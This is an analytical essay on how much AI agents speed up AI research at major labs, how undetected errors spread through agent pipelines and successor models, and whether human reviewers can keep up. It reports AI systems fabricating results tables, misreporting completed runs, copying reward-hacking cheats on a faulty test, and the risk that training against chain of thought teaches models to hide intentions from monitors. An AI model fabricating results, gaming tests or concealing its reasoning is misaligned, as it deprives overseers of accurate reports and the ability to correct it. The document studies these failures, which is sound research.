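OpenAI has published two detailed reports on its own research staff. The first, *Research acceleration*, came out in September 2026. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

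The 3.1 figure measures activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, summed over all the agents working at once, including those that other agents launched. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding a serious bug.

In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts lines of code and experiments among the outputs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were by then running for 5.7 workdays per researcher, and the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

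The share of tasks that agents finish without help is more informative. Between March and October, it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over the same months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

A rough calculation shows what these rates are worth. Suppose that a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends a quarter of an hour writing the request and another quarter checking the result, and does the whole task personally if the agent has failed:

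```
researcher's time = 0.25 + 0.25 + (chance of failure × 3)

March:    0.5 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.8 hours    3 / 2.8 ≈ 1.1 times faster
October:  0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours    3 / 2.1 ≈ 1.4 times faster
```

In March, delegating such a task saved almost no time. By October it saved nearly an hour. The calculation understates the savings, because a failed attempt often leaves something usable and a single hint may fix it. Skipping the check saves a quarter of an hour, but the researcher then can't tell the 46% of results that are right from the others, unless the program crashes or the agent reports that it has failed.

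People still step in often on longer tasks. OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months before its September report had needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain outcome. By its own definition, OpenAI had by then reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

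Success also varies widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average doesn't show this variation, and under Amdahl's law the tasks that agents do badly will limit how much faster research becomes overall.

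OpenAI's experiment counts are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips run more experiments even without agents. Falling attendance at office hours is better evidence that agents remove obstacles. Several teams held these sessions for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but fewer people came during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

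In a survey of OpenAI staff, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If the team would be smaller for the same three months, the remaining 60% would have to do at least as much with agents as the full team would without them. That implies a gain of about two thirds per person (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7), far below what 5.7 agent-workdays might suggest. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

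In its September report, OpenAI says it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. It doesn't claim that its research has sped up as much as the measures have risen.

### Code and fixed tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had stayed flat. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Agents also write code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But no one would have spent four years on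 those errors, so the fixes did not speed up the next model's development by four years.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought hard about the question and software developers are known to overestimate such gains. In May, an outside reviewer, METR (2026), examined an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk and criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems.

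Giving every model the same task avoids some of these difficulties. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

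Code that runs four times faster takes 75% less time, and code that runs 52 times faster takes 98% less, so the time saved grows much less than these multiples do. The result also depends on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. In production, engineers have usually removed the obvious waste already, and any one piece of code is a small part of the whole. AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Still, on the fixed task, Claude went from below a skilled person's level to far above it within a year. That task had a clear goal and a reliable evaluator, and human review adds least on problems of this kind.

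### What the weak-to-strong result is worth

Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision went further, because the agents also designed the experiments. Its scores show how much of a gap each team closed:

```
share of gap closed = (result − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's full score − weak teacher's score)
```

The full score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the full score is 80%. The two human researchers closed 23% of the gap, which would bring the strong model to 64.6%. The agents closed 97%, which would bring it to 79.4%.

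The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at about $22 an hour. If the two people each worked a 40-hour week, the agents put in ten times as many hours. Some of their advantage therefore came from doing more work, not from having better ideas. But the amount of work they can do is also what makes agents attractive, since a laboratory can run nine of them round the clock and let them share their findings, but can't easily hire nine specialists for five days.

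The result is extraordinary as output, but it is uncertain how much progress it represents, because the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. The purpose of such research is to learn how to supervise very capable models, and a method that works only on small ones hasn't yet achieved that. Testing whether it transfers requires experiments on large models, which are slow and expensive however fast the agents work. Counting only the agents' five days leaves out these tests and the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric, all of which limit the total speed-up by Amdahl's law.

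OpenAI's mathematics results also needed work after they were produced, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

### Are the models improving faster?

The most direct way to measure progress is to see whether new models improve faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to do this at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October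 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

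AI assistance is only one possible cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the figure would be about 1.3 times.

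The figures from the laboratories look less contradictory once they stand side by side:

| Measure | Counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Activity | 3.1 workdays per human workday |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | Output | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own work, March 2026 | Output | 4 times as much |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, since October 2025 | Progress | 1.9 times as fast |
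| Pace at which Google DeepMind's models improve, October 2026 | Progress | No significant change |

Amdahl's law predicts a pattern like this. If half of the work at Anthropic had become eight times faster and the other half had not changed, the work overall would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Nobody outside the company knows the real proportions, so the calculation shows only that Anthropic could produce eight times as much code while progressing less than twice as fast.

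METR measured improvement only on well-defined tasks, a limit that headlines tend to omit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for instance, reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Research without a clear goal may have sped up much less.

Even small differences in the estimate have become contentious. In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" sounded more certain than the evidence allowed.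 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

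Huxiu reports that in September AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change) were fully autonomous. Google DeepMind counted a request as fully autonomous if a person gave instructions fewer than three times, so some of these still involved human guidance. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent over several rounds or rewrote central parts themselves.

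A few weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. In an interview on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is much looser than AI building its successors without people.

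Both statements may be right. The October finding used data up to September, and newer models may have helped more since then. AI could also contribute a lot while the trend stays the same. Huxiu argues that research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and steady gains then require rapidly growing numbers of experiments and amounts of computing. If so, AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. No index of capabilities can show what would have happened without AI. Still, a measurement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview about successful products.

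The same difficulty affects every laboratory. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) explains that companies mostly report their successes, and that it is hard to separate what AI contributed from what people did. Inferring the speedup from models' capabilities instead requires first estimating the effects of human research and training compute. Capabilities also lag behind research because they can be measured only once a model exists. An acceleration that began in November 2026 might not be visible in any benchmark until 2027.

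Model improvement has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. Developers had changed several things within a few months, including how they trained models and how much computing the models used to answer a question. Faster improvement therefore doesn't by itself prove that AI is doing the research, although the shift to reasoning models can't explain all of the later rise at Anthropic, because METR's baseline already includes the first of them.

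In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged from the evidence around the release of Mythos Preview that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He suspected that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that model, but METR's later finding about compute at Anthropic counts against this. His general view has held up better, since a gain of 1.3 to 1.7 times is noticeable but well short of an explosion.

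### Waiting for chips

Experiments, like review, can be slow. They need chips, and a training run can take months however quickly an agent wrote the code. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as others disappear. Huxiu notes that new data centres depend on chip deliveries and construction work that take years. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, named shortages of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as one of the constraints.

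This changes the arithmetic of the 100-day project. Suppose that 30 of its 80 days of designing, building and testing go on training runs that AI can't shorten, and that AI does the other 50 days' work ten times faster:

| Review | Other work | Training runs | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 5 days | 30 days | 55 days | 1.8 |
| 5 days | 5 days | 30 days | 40 days | 2.5 |
| None | 5 days | 30 days | 35 days | 2.9 |

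Dropping all review raises the project's speedup from 3.6 to 12.5 times if the wait for training is left out, but only from 1.8 to 2.9 times if it is included. The second gain is still worth having, but the company gives up all of its review to move less than twice as fast as it would with review.

Agents can get around part of this limit by getting more research out of the same chips. They can find a bug before it ruins an expensive run, test an idea on a small model first, or make the training code more efficient. How far this can go is one of the main disagreements about an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of chips will slow automated research much less if good ideas can largely replace computing power.

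When chips are scarce, a delay to one project also matters less to the laboratory overall. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, new security restrictions in August cut the computing given to its Astra models by 59.2% within a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other uses for the chips, so chips need not sit idle while a design waits three days for a reviewer.

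Reviewers hold back the whole laboratory only if they handle fewer designs than its chips do:

```
designs finished per week = the smallest of:
    designs that agents can propose
    designs that chips can test
    designs that people can review
```

If agents propose 200 designs a week, and people can review 50 but the chips can test only 40, testing is the limit. Hiring more reviewers or dropping review would not increase the number of designs finished. If people can review only ten, review is the limit, and the pressure to drop it will be strong. Small software changes tend to fall into this second case, because each test needs very little computing and agents can produce thousands of changes. Large training runs are the opposite, because a laboratory can afford only a few of them and a two-day review adds about 2% to a run that takes three months.

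## How undetected errors spread

Error propagation is the spread of an undetected error into later designs, results or AI models. The harm depends on what people and agents build on the error. A wrong number does little damage in a report that nobody uses, but it can mislead dozens of later experiments if agents take it as their starting point.

Undetected errors spread in three ways. In a long project, each step relies on the steps before it, so an early error can affect later results. Agents working in parallel read and copy one another's work, which can include errors. An AI model can also pass flaws to its successors through the code it writes, the data it produces and the training it helps to run.

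### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose an agent works through a project of 100 steps, gets each step right 99% of the time, and spoils the whole result with a single undetected error. The figures are only an illustration. They give the project a 37% chance of success:

```
no checker:                       0.99^100    ≈ 37%
checker catches 90% of errors:    0.999^100   ≈ 90%
checker shares half the agent's
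blind spots:                      0.9945^100  ≈ 58%
```

In the second line, a checker examines every step and the agent fixes the errors it finds, so an undetected error occurs on average once in 1,000 steps. This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. But an AI checker that learned from much the same data as the agent may overlook the same mistakes. In the third line, the checker misses half of the agent's errors for this reason and catches 90% of the rest. The chance of an undetected error at each step is then 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055, because the checker catches only 45% of all errors instead of 90%.

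*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how work degrades over many steps. In the study, 19 AI models edited documents from 52 professions, and each edit was followed by a second one meant to undo it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge the files again. A perfect model would restore the original every time, so any difference after ten round trips, or 20 edits, was damage.

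The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and kept 81%, a loss of about 1% per edit. Short tests predicted the results of longer ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% of the content after two edits, but only 48% and 64% by the end.

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Design loops also mostly edit programs, and Python code was the only kind of document that most of the models (17 of 19) kept almost intact. The result is more worrying for the reports, plans and records that accompany the code.

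VentureBeat reports that about 80% of the damage came from sparse failures rather than from tiny errors adding up. The calculation above assumes that errors are spread evenly. If one project in ten instead contained ten errors and the other nine contained none, the average step would still be 99% reliable, but 90% of projects would succeed. A company would then gain more from spotting the project that has gone badly wrong than from checking every step a little more closely.

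### Checkers with the same blind spots

How often AI models make the same mistakes is a question that researchers can measure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied two models that judge the same claims, and used a standard formula for how often both accept a false one:

```
both wrong = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
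```

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both models, so the second catches 95% of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers, 2.1% get past both, and the second model catches 79% of the first one's mistakes.

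One study tested 15 freely available models on five datasets. In some cases, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped less than one might expect. In one analysis, based on judgements read from the models' internal activity, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, that share rose slightly. A company choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

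Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

```
independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
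```

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a few of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. Human annotators share errors too, though less, and scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with one another more often when they are wrong. But they are also wrong less often, so the total number of shared errors can still fall.

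A checker built from the work it checks can also inherit that work's errors. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but wrote a launch program that listed them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the launch program's list. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs, but the agent kept relying on its checker in later reviews.

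Liu and colleagues try to avoid this self-confirmation by giving agents opposing roles, such as a contrarian that looks for weaknesses in every hypothesis. This should help with weak arguments, but probably less with the underlying model's factual errors, since the contrarian has learned the same errors.

### Wrong results in finished papers

A research paper comes at the end of a chain of steps, and other people then build on it, so errors in papers spread easily. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes the first version of Sakana AI's automated research system, reports that the system sometimes invented an entire table of results for experiments it hadn't run. It recommends checking the code by hand before trusting any result.

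In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the system. They gave it two ideas for making recommendation software more energy-efficient, and it came up with ten more. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system meant to vary a setting from 2 to 5 but left it at 2 throughout. It also didn't rerun the method it was comparing against, and so reported an improvement that the new method could not have produced.

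The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers for reasons such as the small dataset, but it missed the serious errors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that an AI reviewer of this kind reads only the text, so it can't tell a table of invented results from a table of real ones.

Beel and colleagues used the now very old GPT-4o, but much stronger agents still make errors of this kind. For their 2026 benchmark, Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend 15 of the scientists' papers. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea, 135 in all. The agents had no time limit and knew the rules in advance, including that every number had to match an entry in the experiment's logs.

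Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 described work that the agent hadn't done. None met the full standard that the scientists had set. Only three agents produced papers that passed the integrity check: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

The check was strict: a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent that came out best. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from a different company. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The 84% failure rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, while the ranking seems to depend on it less. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also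 found differences between agents, with made-up or mismatched results in roughly 5–8% of papers by OpenAI's Codex and 31–36% of those by Claude Code.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand to find where the unsupported ones came from. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. For instance, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's.

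A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around each number with the label of its source. People confirmed 78 of 85 numbers that it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were also correct, so a person still has to check those before calling them wrong. Liu and colleagues' system stores results and matches each number to the conditions of its experiment, which should catch some of the same mistakes.

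### How cheating passes between agents

Agents in a team can pick up bad habits from each other, as well as wrong numbers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents cheat because they have seen others do it, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered every experiment, writing down the design, predictions and analysis before running it.

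Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer just for that test.

In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label showed whether each piece had been "accepted", which meant only that it had passed the visible tests. The main results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were:

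| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The jump to 94% is far too large to be explained by differences between the experiments. One accepted cheat was enough to produce most of this effect.

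The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows them a method, because a cheat was the only code that had ever passed the faulty test. Labeling a cheat "rejected" removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

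After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy way to contain the problem.

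Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.

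Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid suggests that a system should label work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests.

The rates won't carry over to ordinary design loops, because no agent could pass every test without cheating, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and four fifths of the agents ran on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. That doesn't settle which company's models are safer, because, according to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far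 more often than GPT-5.5. The same study found that code review reduced cheats in the finished work, but that reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Flaws passed to the next model

An error in a team's record lasts as long as the record does, but an error in a trained model can outlast the project, the team and the model itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and nobody knew why.

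The cause was a reward in training. OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to offer a playful "Nerdy" personality, and the program that scored this style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI explains that training can carry a rewarded habit into other situations, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training data. Staff searched GPT-5.5's training data and also found many mentions of goblins.

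By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company removed the reward and filtered the data for later models, but it had to add an instruction in its coding tool to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. Anyone can search a dataset for the word "goblin", but a tendency to overlook a certain kind of bug would be much harder to find because no single word identifies it.

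A more serious error involved the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that models produce before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to leave its intentions out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error made the reasoning visible to the system that assigns rewards in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

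Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that inspecting 100 random episodes would probably have been enough to find the error, and a short calculation supports this:

```
chance that 100 random episodes include a faulty one:
    8% of episodes faulty:       1 − 0.92^100    > 99.9%
    0.01% of episodes faulty:    1 − 0.9999^100  ≈ 1%
```

The second line matters because a separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and spot checks would almost certainly have missed it. The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows what to look for. Redwood Research doesn't think these errors are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It worries more about what they imply for a future in which AI agents do most of the work and people inspect less of it.

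*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that flaws which reach a trained model are expensive to fix, because the model must be retrained, and that people may not be able to detect them at all. An engineer can delete a faulty line in a sorting routine, but training spreads the effect of faulty data over billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody knows which of them to change. An instruction like the one about goblins leaves the tendency in place, and extra training may remove it only in the situations the developers thought to include. Starting again from clean data is the surest remedy, but it can take months and a great many chips.

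The longer a flaw goes undetected, the more models it can affect. If a laboratory starts a new model every two months and takes six months to discover a flaw in its shared training data, three more models will have started training on the flawed data. Lessons that agents store as text are much easier to correct. Liu and colleagues' system keeps notes on past failures for use in later projects and halves the weight of each note every 30 days, so a mistaken note loses influence over time. A person can also delete it.

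### When automation finds errors faster than it makes them

One reply to these concerns is that human research is also full of errors, and that automation can find them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers. In 2016 its developers reported checking about 250,000 results and finding at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. People had written, reviewed and published those papers without having time to redo the calculations.

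AI agents can check more than sums. OpenAI's Codex helped trace the goblins by comparing answers that mentioned them with answers that didn't. Agents also make it cheap to redo work. Beel and colleagues generated seven papers for $42 in total, so rerunning them all after fixing a bug would cost less than paying a researcher for a day. A human team that finds a mistake in last year's experiments often can't afford to repeat them.

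Whether errors pile up depends on how quickly they arrive and how long they last:

```
undetected errors = new errors per week × average weeks until someone finds them
```

Suppose a human team makes ten errors a week and takes 20 weeks to find each one. At any time, its work contains about 200 undetected errors. Agents then do eight times as much work at the same error rate, so they make 80 errors a week. If automatic checks find each error within two weeks, the total falls to 160, and the work is more reliable than before. If the checks take five weeks, the total rises to 400.

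Shared blind spots can reverse the good result. Suppose the checks find 76 of each week's 80 errors within two weeks, but every checker misses the other four, which last for 100 weeks. At any time, there would be up to 152 undetected errors of the first kind and 400 of the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few long-lived errors each week can come to outnumber all the others.

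Automation is likely to remove more errors than it adds where tests are exact, agents keep full records, and rerunning the work takes few resources. A sorting routine meets all three conditions, since a computer can test it again every night. Training data for a new model often meets none of them. The danger is greatest when the new model will also check the data for its successor, because a blind spot in the new model then weakens the test that should find it.

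## Whether people can still review the work

A company loses little by dropping human review if the review has already stopped finding flaws. Reviewers need time to examine a design and enough skill to recognise its flaws. Automation reduces both, because agents produce more than people can read and people get less practice at doing the work.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The problem is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators who had controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it and took over if something went wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that both watching and taking over were harder than they looked.

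People are bad at watching for rare faults. In experiments, even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. A plant can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. To keep operators alert, some managers made them write down the readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise get into the habit of clicking "approve" on changes to a program without noticing what the changes are.

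Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice, and an operator usually has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually. Their successors would lack that practice, so a company might not notice the loss of skill until the first generation retired.

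The third difficulty is the most relevant to automated research. A company installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than the person can follow, because the person can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

The half-hour limit on watching dials doesn't directly apply to reviewing a design, because the reviewer can stop to think without the code changing. But a reviewer who has approved fifty good changes in a row has little reason to expect a flaw in the next one. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked well for a long time.

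Automation can still be the right choice. Airliners have become much safer since 1983 while computers have taken over more of the flying, but airlines also pay for pilots to practise emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge recommended simulator practice for plant operators, or a short period of manual control in each shift. She added that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely step in.

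### A quiz on code they had just written

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use AI still learn what they need to check its work. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

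The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The raw difference in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is about three quarters of the typical spread in scores, and chance alone would produce one this large in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

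The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those developers learned.

The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by their habits:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
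|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

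The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Using AI therefore doesn't have to prevent learning. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own habits, so the ones who asked questions may have been more curious or more able.

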